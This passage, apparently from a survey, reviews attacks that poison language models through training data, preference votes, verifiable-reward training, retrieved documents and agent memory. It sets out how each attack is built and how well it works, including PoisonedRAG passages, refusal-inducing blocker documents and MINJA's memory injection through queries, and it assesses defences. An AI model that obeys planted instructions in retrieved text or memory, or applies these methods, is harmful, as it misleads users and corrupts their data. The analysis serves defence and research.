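where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour substantially. Their equation suggests otherwise for this model. It predicts that 0.1% poison raises mentions from 0.06% to 0.07%, 1% raises them to about 0.25%, and 3% to about 4.5%. Most of the effect comes at rates of several per cent, which is where Rando and Tramèr also found that their attack began to work.

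The backdoors could spread to triggers that were never in the data. In one test, the current year was given as 2024 or 2025 in poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 in clean ones. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023, but fell to 27 for 2024 and 2025, 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. A developer who removed every example with the attacker's two dates from the test set could still detect the backdoor by testing a later year.

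### Ranking an answer and writing it

A model trained with DPO, like one trained with PPO, can learn to rank the attacker's preferred answer higher without often writing it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO run to make the model express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The model learned to rank the poisoned answers higher, but this carried over only partially to what it wrote on new prompts. The paper suggests that this is because DPO trains only on the difference between two answers, so it can satisfy the loss by making the rejected answer less likely without making the attacker's answer likely.

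Theoretical results on how much poison preference training can tolerate depend on whether the attacker adds new preference pairs or flips the labels on existing ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis which concludes that an attacker who adds pairs may need a large number of them. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) looks for the fewest labels an attacker must flip in an existing dataset. It finds that this number can be reduced most when pairs far outnumber the features the reward model uses, because many labels then carry redundant information.

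### Votes from ordinary users

An attacker may be able to poison preference data without working as an annotator, because some of it comes from the public. One of the two datasets that *Best-of-Venom* (2024) poisoned takes its preferences from the up- and down-votes of an online community, and companies also train on users' ratings of chatbot answers.

A user can write prompts and vote on a model's answers, but can't write the answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way round this limit. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the answer only when it gives the false one. The randomness matters because voting can't reinforce an answer the model never gives, and has little effect on one it always gives. GPT-5 chose the false statement in 43% of trials, so the prompt works on a more capable model,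 but the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the votes.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They used KTO, which learns from votes on individual responses and doesn't need pairs. Before training, the model chose a false claim about invented animals in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the target question to the prompt. Guessing would give about 50%, so the attack without the added question may have made the model unsure without convincing it of the claim.

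On open questions, however, the model went back to its original answers about the animals and about false financial news, even with as many as 2,000 poisoned examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000, half of all the data, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code. With only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs switched off a check that protects connections to websites. The model could already write such code, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it has already learned is easier than replacing a fact.

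They also repeated the test on invented animals with DPO and describe the effect as comparable, but their figures are much lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. In the multiple-choice tests of financial news with KTO, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as in pretraining. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. A company could not rely on honest votes to outweigh such an attacker's votes, but limiting how many votes from one user enter the training data might work better.

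Defences with a mathematical guarantee have so far covered much simpler systems. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies an attacker who adapts as new ratings arrive and tests its method on a reward model that is only a weighted sum of text features.

### When a program gives the reward

Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem and a program marks each one right or wrong, so there are no human preferences to poison. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can still plant a backdoor by adding training problems, without changing the program that marks the answers.

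Each poisoned problem combines a mathematics question with a harmful request. The prompt also contains a rule, which serves as the trigger, and worked examples in which a refusal ends the reply before the mathematics answer. The program checks only the mathematics, so the model receives full reward if it complies and then solves the problem, and none if it refuses and leaves the question unanswered.

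The training algorithm compares the rewards within each group of answers:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. Guo and colleagues therefore chose the problems on which results varied most, measuring this on other open models instead of the victim's. As with the coin-flip prompts, the attack works only if the model sometimes gives the unwanted answer, which training then makes more common.

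The researchers added 200 poisoned problems to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000, an average of about 2%. For Llama3-8B trained on mathematics, the harmful-answer rate with the trigger rose to 75.7%, compared with 10.7% after clean training. Mathematics scores were about the same either way. Across the five models and three kinds of task in the main results, the harmful-answer rate averaged 69% with poison and 15% without, a rise of 54 percentage points. The paper reports a larger average increase, 73%, but it is not clear how the researchers calculated it.

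The attack needs less poisoned data than Rando and Tramèr's, probably because its prompts steer the model towards the harmful answers that the attack then rewards. The prompts also make the attack easier to detect, because a reviewer would have good reason to question a harmful request in the middle of a mathematics problem, whereas such requests are normal in preference data about safety.

Some developers use a language model to grade answers that no simple program can check. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes short, empty phrases that such graders wrongly mark as correct. A model in training can discover these phrases by itself and end up writing little else. Because this can happen without an attacker, a sudden change in behaviour during such training doesn't prove that someone has tampered with the data.

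## Poisoning the documents a model retrieves

Unlike a poisoned training example, which must first change a model's weights, a poisoned document in a retrieval store can do harm as soon as the system indexes it, because the model reads the document while answering. The attacker has to write text that the system will retrieve for the target question and that the model will then repeat.

### How a retriever ranks passages

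Most research on these attacks assumes dense retrieval, in which the retriever compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d and puts the k best matches into the prompt. The comparison is often by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Some retrievers use the dot product, q · d, without dividing by the lengths.

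A retriever scores each passage by how closely its topic matches the question's, so a false passage about kettles can score as high as a true one for a question about kettles. Adding ten million passages about gardening would not change the ranking for that question, because a passage's score doesn't depend on what else is in the store.

### Two conditions a poisoned passage must meet

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The poisoned passage must be among the top k retrieved for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues check the generation condition with the passage as the model's only context, because they reason that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

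The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. A convincing false report contains an answer but may rank too low for the model ever to see it. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

S is there to get the passage retrieved, I carries the false information, and ⊕ means that one follows the other.

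Suppose a user asks which kettle won this year's safety award, and the system retrieves five passages. Its document store has five passages that correctly name brand A, with similarity scores of 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.65. Everything else scores below 0.60. An attacker wants the system to answer brand B. All the scores are invented.

| What the attacker adds | Score | What the model sees (k = 5) |
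|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5 correct articles |
| A false report | 0.63 | 5 correct articles |
| A copy of the question | 1.00 | The copy and 4 correct articles |
| The question followed by the false report | 0.86 | 1 false passage, 4 correct articles |
| Five passages of that kind | 0.82 to 0.86 | 5 false passages |
| The same five, but the user words the question differently | 0.72 to 0.77 | 3 false passages, 2 correct articles |

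In the last row, the correct articles keep the same scores, while the attacker's passages score lower because they no longer match the question word for word. If the system retrieved ten passages for the original question, the model would see all five false passages and all five correct articles.

### How PoisonedRAG builds its passages

The attacker in PoisonedRAG can't read the document store or query the victim's language model, but knows the exact question. They ask their own language model to write a text, I, of about 30 words that would lead to the chosen answer. They then give that model the text with the question, and try again if it doesn't give the chosen answer. This took between one and three attempts on average.

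If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, S is simply the question. If they have the retriever's weights, they can start from the question and swap tokens to maximise

Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S ⊕ I))

where Q is the question, f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim is the similarity function. The gradient of the score shows which swaps are likely to help.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public document stores, using 100 questions for each, all with one short factual answer. For each question, they planted five passages and the system retrieved five. The table gives the results for PaLM 2, a then-current Google model.

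| Store | Passages in store | Planted share of retrieved passages | Success without retriever access | Success with retriever access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 91% | 90% |

The third column shows results for the attack without retriever access. Retriever access raised that share on two of the stores but did not raise the success rate on any. Zou and colleagues suspect that swapping tokens slightly damages the passage's meaning, and that a copy of the question may also make the model more likely to give the attacker's answer.

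An attack counted as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's output. Checking the Natural Questions answers by hand lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4 from 97% to 92%, so the automatic measure is somewhat too high.

Tests of each part alone support the two conditions. On Natural Questions, copies of the question filled the prompt but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The false text without the question made up 48% of the retrieved passages and produced the attacker's answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the false text was retrieved almost every time even without the question, because it was already similar enough to the questions.

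Zou and colleagues emphasise that five passages were enough in a store of millions, which makes the attack sound harder than it was. The prompt had room for only five retrieved passages, so five planted ones left the model with almost no correct evidence. The attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of questions in a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, as one would expect if only passages on the same subject compete. The number of planted passages in the prompt mattered much more than the size of the store. The success rate rose with that number and became very high once planted passages were in the majority.

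### Documents that wait for a trigger

An attacker who doesn't know the question in advance can use a trigger word. In Phantom, a 2024 attack by Harsh Chaudhari and colleagues, the retriever fetches the planted document whenever a question contains that word. If the word were a company's name, the attack could affect any question that names the company.

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes how the Phantom attack builds its poisoned document from three pieces of text. The first makes the retriever fetch the document when the trigger appears, the second makes a fixed output more likely, and the third directly instructs the model to produce that output. To optimise the first two, the attacker needs the weights of both the retriever and the language model. Shafran and colleagues object that this requirement rules out many realistic cases.

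Other attacks replace that requirement with a different one. Tran and colleagues describe AIP, an attack that needs no access to weights but requires the victim to adopt an instruction prompt containing the trigger phrase. In TrojanRAG, the attacker trains the retriever to fetch planted text when a trigger is present, so the victim must install the attacker's retriever.

### One document that makes the system refuse

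An attacker may want a system to give no answer at all. A business could hide bad reviews from AI summaries this way. Shafran and colleagues call this attack jamming, and point out that users can't fact-check a refusal and won't find it unusual, since models often say they lack information.

The attacker plants a single "blocker" document to make the system refuse to answer a particular question. They don't know which retriever or language model the system uses, but they know the exact question, can query the system as often as they like, and can keep editing their document. The document begins with the question, which put it in the top five retrieved documents more than 97% of the time. After the question comes a string of 50 tokens. At each step, the attacker tries 32 replacements for one token and keeps whichever brings the system's response closest to a refusal.

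The attack stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had previously answered, depending on the model, the retriever, the document store and the type of refusal. The models tested were open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which developers have since replaced.

The search took 160 steps on average, so each blocker needed about 5,000 queries. The attacker also has to change the document in the store before each query. If the store updated its index once an hour, the queries would take about seven months. Running the search on a copy of the system would be faster, but the attacker would need to know which model to copy. Blockers made for one of the small models jammed larger commercial and open models in at most 13% of cases. Searching directly against three commercial models from 2024 worked better, with success rates of 30% for GPT-4o mini, 10% for GPT-4o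 and 30% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each test used only ten questions.

An attacker can instead plant an instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse. This takes much less computation because it needs no search, and it reached 90% in some tests. It is prompt injection, so it works only on models that obey instructions in retrieved text.

Safety training may make jamming easier. Of three models with about 7 billion weights, the one that scored highest for trustworthiness on a public safety benchmark was also the easiest to jam. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the link is plausible because an attacker can exploit a model's readiness to refuse.

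### One fluent passage

Planting one passage per question takes less writing than planting five, and leaves less to hide. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. AuthChain, another attack from 2025, uses a single document written as a self-contained chain of evidence with signs of authority.

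*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) also tries to make the passage read naturally. The attacker needs the weights of a retriever. They start with the passage that already ranks first for the question and replace tokens, up to three at a time, to keep its similarity to the question high. A limit on perplexity rules out changes that make the text read badly. A language model then adds a sentence containing the false claim in the same style.

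Qian's experiments illustrate the conflict between the two conditions. When he added the false claim to the original top-ranked passage, the combined text reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions, compared with 84.6% when he added it to the optimised passage.

The system gave the model five passages. GPT-4 judged that the model endorsed the false claim for 57.5% of questions on a store of 361,000 Wikipedia passages, and for 54.8% on the full MS MARCO store. In a test with optimised passages that contained no false claim, GPT-4 still counted 21.3% of answers as successes, so the claim itself may account for only about 36 of the 57.5 percentage points.

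The poisoned passages were hard for people to spot. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing flagged 14.7% of them as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of ordinary passages. With only 150 passages of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

Qian also re-ran PoisonedRAG with one passage instead of five, and it succeeded 48.2% of the time. This is a useful correction to the original 97%, but the re-run may have understated the attack's strength. The planted passage reached the top ten for only 78.6% of questions, whereas Shafran and colleagues reached the top five more than 97% of the time just by starting their document with the question. Qian's PoisonedRAG passages also had a perplexity of 413, compared with 28 for ordinary text, which is surprisingly high for an attack that can consist of a normal question followed by fluent prose. He may have used a version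 closer to the one that swaps tokens. SilentRetrieval's advantage over PoisonedRAG is therefore less certain than it looks from the figures.

### Five passages that don't look alike

Five passages that make the same claim in similar words are easier to recognise as a group, and some filters look for such groups among the passages retrieved. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to avoid such detection. The attacker knows the question and the correct answer, and doesn't need access to the retriever, although one version of the attack uses the retriever's weights.

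Four of the five passages support the false answer, each in its own style and with its own reasons. A program rejects passages that share too much wording. The fifth passage raises a doubt about the evidence for the correct answer, without naming that answer, and then describes a later check that favours the false one. It is meant to give the model a reason to choose the attacker's answer when correct passages are also in its input.

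Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the false answer and left out the correct one. Without a defence, their attack did no better than PoisonedRAG. Across three models and two stores, the version without retriever access succeeded 85% to 92% of the time, compared with 86% to 92% for PoisonedRAG. The variety helped against filters such as TrustRAG, which looks for clusters. With TrustRAG in place, their attack's average success rate on HotpotQA was 29%, compared with 2.3% for PoisonedRAG.

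When Chen and colleagues replaced the doubting passage with another supporting passage, the average success rate fell from 64.7% to 57.4% across all their tests, most of which included a defence.

The table compares what the four main attacks require. All of them assume that the attacker can add text to the store and knows the target question.

| Attack | Passages per question | What else the attacker needs | Success without a defence |
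|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | Nothing | 91% to 99% with PaLM 2 |
| Blocker document | 1 | About 5,000 queries and frequent re-indexing | 28% to 73% |
| SilentRetrieval | 1 | The weights of a retriever | 55% to 58% |
| Divide and Doubt | 5 | The correct answer | 85% to 92% |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and different definitions of success.

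### When the attacker doesn't know the exact question

Some questions are predictable. Shafran and colleagues mention systems that fill in standard questionnaires or offer users a fixed set of questions. But most people word their own questions, so it matters how well an attack works when the wording changes.

Attacks that use plain false statements survive rewording fairly well. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword their target questions, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. In Qian's harder test, the false answer had to persist through three rewordings, and SilentRetrieval's success rate fell from 57.5% to 38.9%.

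Blocker documents did much worse. The retriever usually still fetched them for a reworded question, but they blocked the answer at most 16% of the time. This is probably because a false statement keeps its meaning however the user words the question, whereas the blocker's string of tokens works only in a prompt very close to the one the attacker tuned it for.

When an agent chooses its own search terms, the attacker has to guess those terms as well as the user's question. Against such an agent, PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three stores. These rates are well below its results on ordinary RAG but still high enough to be a serious problem.

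Xu and colleagues found that most research on retrieval poisoning studies attacks on a single known question. A few attacks target many questions at once. Tran and colleagues describe one, UniC-RAG, which groups a sample of questions by similarity and optimises a small set of shared texts to cover them. The attacker needs the retriever's weights, and how well the texts work depends on how closely the sample matches what users ask.

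The experiments also insert passages directly into the store. A real attacker usually writes a whole page, which the system then splits into passages. If the split falls between the question and the false claim, neither passage will meet both conditions. Short passages reduce this risk, and PoisonedRAG's passages would fit easily within the 100-word chunks that Zou and colleagues used for Wikipedia. A passage that opens with a question would look natural on an FAQ page but odd in an encyclopedia article.

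### Competing documents and larger k

Benchmark questions such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" have one short answer, and a handful of passages can determine which answer the model gives. A question about whether a product is worth buying may have hundreds of relevant reviews, so five planted passages would be less likely to fill the prompt. An attack could be easier than in laboratory tests when almost nothing else has been written about the subject, as with the invented hot-dog championship that chatbots repeated within a day.

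Retrieving more passages lets in more correct evidence. Zou and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG's success rate began to fall once k was larger than the number of planted passages. Shafran and colleagues tested their single blocker with four values of k:

| Passages retrieved (k) | Questions blocked, Llama-2-7B | Questions blocked, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 72% |
| 5 | 66% | 39% |
| 7 | 59% | 38% |
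| 10 | 51% | 26% |

The benefit of a larger k differs greatly between the two models, and even at k = 10 the attack often worked. An attacker can also respond by planting more passages. This is easy on a website they own, but on a wiki each edit is another chance for someone to notice.

A larger store helps somewhat if the extra passages include relevant ones. Qian increased the store from 100,000 to 21 million passages while still planting one poisoned passage per question. The share of planted passages that ranked in the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the attack's success rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. Qian attributes the larger drop in success rate to competition from correct passages in the prompt.

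### Reranking and hybrid search

Many deployed systems add other steps to the basic dense search that most of these experiments attack. Hybrid search combines vector similarity with a keyword score, usually BM25, which scores passages higher when they share rare words with the question. A reranker is a second model that processes the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the list. Reranking is slower than comparing vectors, so systems apply it only to the best candidates.

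Qian tested SilentRetrieval against reranking and hybrid search. In the rows marked "adaptive", the attacker knew about the reranker and included its score when optimising the passage. For hybrid search, the attacker also tried to match the question's keywords.

| Retrieval method | Planted passage in top ten | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dense only | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Hybrid | 79.2% | 52.3% |
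| Dense with reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Dense with reranker, adaptive | 79.4% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid with reranker | 67.3% | 41.5% |
| Hybrid with reranker, adaptive | 71.6% | 44.1% |

Both methods help, but neither comes close to stopping the attack, and the adaptive attacker regains some of the lost success. The adaptive attack took about three times as long per passage as the non-adaptive one. Larger rerankers kept out more of the planted passages, but Qian tried the adaptive attack only on the smallest reranker, and the attacker used a reranker from the same family. An attacker who had to guess the reranker would probably regain less.

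These methods are limited as defences for a basic reason: they measure relevance, and the attacker's passage is relevant. Zou and colleagues found the same problem in Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that assess retrieved passages before using them. PoisonedRAG still succeeded against them 73% to 87% of the time without access to the retriever. Filters that compare passages with one another, and schemes that choose the answer by a vote across passages, use signals other than relevance.

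### Newer retrievers and newer models

The main retriever in three of the four studies is Contriever, an open model from the early 2020s, and results for it may not hold for other retrievers. When Chen and colleagues switched to DPR, it retrieved only 43% of their planted passages, compared with 86% for Contriever, and the attack's success rate without a defence fell from 85.5% to 61.8%. A third retriever, ANCE, was about as vulnerable as Contriever. DPR is the oldest of the three, so newer retrievers aren't necessarily safer.

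Qian tested passages made for Contriever on two commercial encoders, which is closer to what an outsider could do to a company's system. The passages reached the top ten for 64.7% of questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and 57.2% with Cohere's embed-v3. The attack success rates were 39.8% and 34.6%, respectively.

There is less evidence about newer language models. Chen and colleagues re-ran PoisonedRAG on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and it had a success rate of 86% to 92%, so the attack was not specific to the models of 2023. But no model attacked in these four studies is newer than 2024, and most of the newer ones are small. Chen and colleagues wrote the attack passages with GPT-5 mini, which is newer than the three models they attacked.

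The closest evidence on a current assistant comes from live audits, such as the Global Disinformation Index's test of Claude Sonnet 5. The test covered topics with little mainstream coverage, so it most resembles an attack in which planted passages fill the prompt. It gives little indication of how the model would respond to one false passage and four correct ones.

A model can also resist a false passage by relying on what it learned in training. Qian found that SilentRetrieval tended to fail on well-established facts such as the speed of light, and attributed about 18% of the attack's failures to the model's own knowledge. More capable models may know more such facts, but that would help least with recent events, obscure products and a company's internal documents, which are among the main reasons for using retrieval.

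## Poisoning an assistant's long-term memory

An assistant's long-term memory is also a store of text that the model reads before answering, but the assistant writes the entries itself, based on its conversations with users and the pages, emails and files it reads for them. An attacker who can get the right text into a session can poison the memory without access to the store.

### How a session becomes a memory

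Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a review of kettles, and hidden text on the page claims that the user prefers brand B. At the end of the session, the assistant condenses the conversation into a few notes, including this preference. A month later, when the user has probably forgotten the review, they ask for help equipping a kitchen, and the system adds the note to the model's prompt.

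*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes memory with two operations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t, and τₜ is the record of that session, including anything the assistant's tools returned. U covers every step in updating the memory, such as extracting facts and merging notes. Before a session starts, the retrieval step ρ uses the user's request, xₜ, to select the notes cₜ given to the model. The attacker in *MemoryDojo* alters one tool result and nothing afterwards. Because the system builds each version of the memory from the previous one, that change can affect many later sessions.

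Merging can also make the damage harder to repair. If the system has already combined a poisoned note with others, the false claim may survive in the merged text after an operator deletes the original note.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack into three stages, all of which must succeed:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

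The last two stages correspond to the retrieval and generation conditions for a poisoned document, but the writing stage is new. The assistant may shorten or reword the attacker's text at this stage, but the attack needs only the meaning to survive. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, found that memories that keep passages whole were the most vulnerable. Summarising the text weakened the poison somewhat, and splitting it into separate facts gave better protection.

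### From write access to ordinary questions

*AgentPoison* (2024), an early attack on agent memory, assumed that the attacker already had limited write access to the memory or document store, according to *MIND* (2026), a later paper on defences. The attacker optimised a trigger so that any question containing it would have a vector in a small, distinctive region. This made the retriever very likely to return the planted records, which contained misleading examples for the agent to imitate. The attack required no model training and worked on three kinds of agent, but the trigger had to appear in the victim's question.

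*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that removes the need for both write access and a trigger. The attacker is an ordinary user who only asks questions. The agent stores past questions with its own reasoning, then retrieves the most similar ones as examples to follow. The attack assumes that all users share one memory.

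Suppose the attacker wants a hospital's agent to return patient B's records whenever a doctor asks about patient A:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now filed under B. The agent accepts this, looks up B, and stores the question with its reasoning.
2. The attacker repeats the question with a shorter note. The agent retrieves its earlier reasoning and follows it again.
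3. After four or five cuts, the note is gone. The memory now contains an ordinary question about A, answered with B's data.

The final entry closely resembles a question a doctor would ask, so the retriever is likely to return it. Dong and colleagues measured injection success as the share of the attacker's questions that produced the intended reasoning, and attack success as the share of the victim's later questions that produced it.

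| Agent and model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Health records (MIMIC-III), GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records (eICU), GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The average success rates are 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. Later accounts usually give them as "above 95%" and "above 70%", but attack success exceeded 70% in only three of the six rows. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* also attributes the figures to three smaller models that a different team tested.

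The agents' performance on unrelated questions fell by less than two percentage points on average in the health and shopping tests. It fell by ten points in the multiple-choice tests, a drop that a developer might notice.

### What was already in the memory

Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's questions with 30 or 50 questions from honest users, none of which mentioned the victim. The attacker asked 10 or 15 different questions about the victim, each in several versions. Almost everything in the memory about the victim therefore came from the attacker.

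Even unrelated honest entries sometimes made the attack less successful. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest questions from 25 to 100, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on eICU and the shopping task. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar to each other, so honest entries about other patients can rank above the poisoned ones.

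In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue that MINJA's test conditions were idealised. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate entries in it, two of them about the victim.

| Honest entries at the start | Attacker's questions | Entries retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
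|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Retrieving more entries helped the attacker in this test, whereas it weakened PoisonedRAG. The honest entries about the victim ranked above the poisoned ones, so a longer list included the poisoned ones too.

The test used only one pair of patients, and its attacker asked far fewer questions than the attacker in the original study. The agent also retrieved entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This method favours short honest questions over poisoned ones with a note attached. The results show that a few honest entries on the same subject can defeat a small attack, but how a persistent attacker would fare remains unknown from this test.

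Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records. But as with documents, an honest record competes with a poisoned one for retrieval only if it resembles the question. A newly admitted patient might have almost no honest records, however large the memory is.

Giving each user a separate memory would block the basic form of MINJA. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but that requires much more access than an ordinary user has.

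### Reaching another person's memory

Even when each user has a separate memory, an attacker can plant text in something the victim's assistant will read. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies documents, web pages and code repositories that cause an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The memory can go unused for several conversations before it affects an answer.

Researchers at New Mexico State University tested a similar attack called GhostWriter. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory*, it planted memories about 98% of the time, and agents later acted on them about 60% of the time. MINJA also planted memories much more easily than it changed the agent's behaviour. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford course project, Arora, Menon and Wang trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. It similarly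 learned to get text stored and retrieved, but struggled to take over a model that based its answers on tool results.

Some attacks depend on a very simple memory system. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises Zombie Agents, an earlier attack through web pages, because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would stop the attack.

Rewriting is a less reliable defence. Another paper titled *MemPoison* (2026), unrelated to the benchmark, presents an attack designed to survive rewriting. The attacker makes the trigger look like a name, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite a text.

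### Why checking single steps can miss an attack

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In an article reprinted by Stuff, the Regina researcher reports that checks of individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggering until their effects appeared in later interactions.

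Some agents behaved more suspiciously at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect. A tester who saw the suspicious behaviour fade might wrongly conclude that the attack had failed, so the researchers recommend judging the whole sequence of stages.

The article gives no detection rates for step-by-step checks or for checks of the whole sequence, but its basic argument is sound. A false note that a certain person's requests are already approved does nothing until that person makes a request. A longer test will reveal the note only if it includes a request from that person, and the tester may not know to include one.

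### Companies that ask to be remembered

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary businesses were trying to influence assistants' memories. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts for this purpose. The prompts came from 31 companies, one of which sold security products, in 14 industries, including health and finance.

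Most of the prompts were behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers advertise as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

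This is good evidence of intent, at least by the toolmakers and the companies that wrote their own prompts. Someone who installed a ready-made button may not have known everything it did. All the prompts contained wording meant to make the effect last, such as "remember" or "in future conversations". Microsoft advises companies to search for links containing such words. If its researchers found their examples that way, they would have missed subtler attempts.

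The effect is unknown because Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request, or whether any recommendation changed. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. The count of 31 companies comes from one source of links, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is across the web.

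Criminal use appears to be rarer. In ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attackers aren't using memory poisoning widely yet and that most demonstrations come from researchers.

### Recorded origin, risk scores and user confirmation

Forcepoint, a security company, proposes that assistants store each memory with its source, a risk score and whether the user confirmed it. TechRadar describes the proposal but reports no test of it, so the article doesn't show how well it would work against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

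Recording the origin should help most when poison comes from a web page or an email. In the *MemPoison* benchmark, text from tools and other agents corrupted memory more often than text from users, which supports treating those sources with more suspicion. But an attacker who knew of the rule could choose a route that the system trusts. The buttons Microsoft found put their prompts in the user's own input field, and MINJA's attacker is a user. Both would appear to come from a legitimate user, although the system could distinguish the button prompts if it also recorded that a link had supplied them. Summaries are also a problem, because one note may combine the user's statements with text from a web page.

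Forms of risk scoring have performed poorly in tests, even against fixed attacks. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1, based on checks such as whether its code was safe and its answer correct. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, leaving the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were poisoned. Every accepted entry had a perfect score of 1.0, so a second check of the scores at retrieval would have removed none of them. The scoring also compared answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital system wouldn't have.

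Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's questions. With a prompt describing the patient-swapping trick, it caught 131 of 135 on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 in the shopping test. With a general prompt, it caught 123 on MIMIC-III and 53 in the shopping test, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless MIMIC-III questions. The attacker didn't adapt to either prompt.

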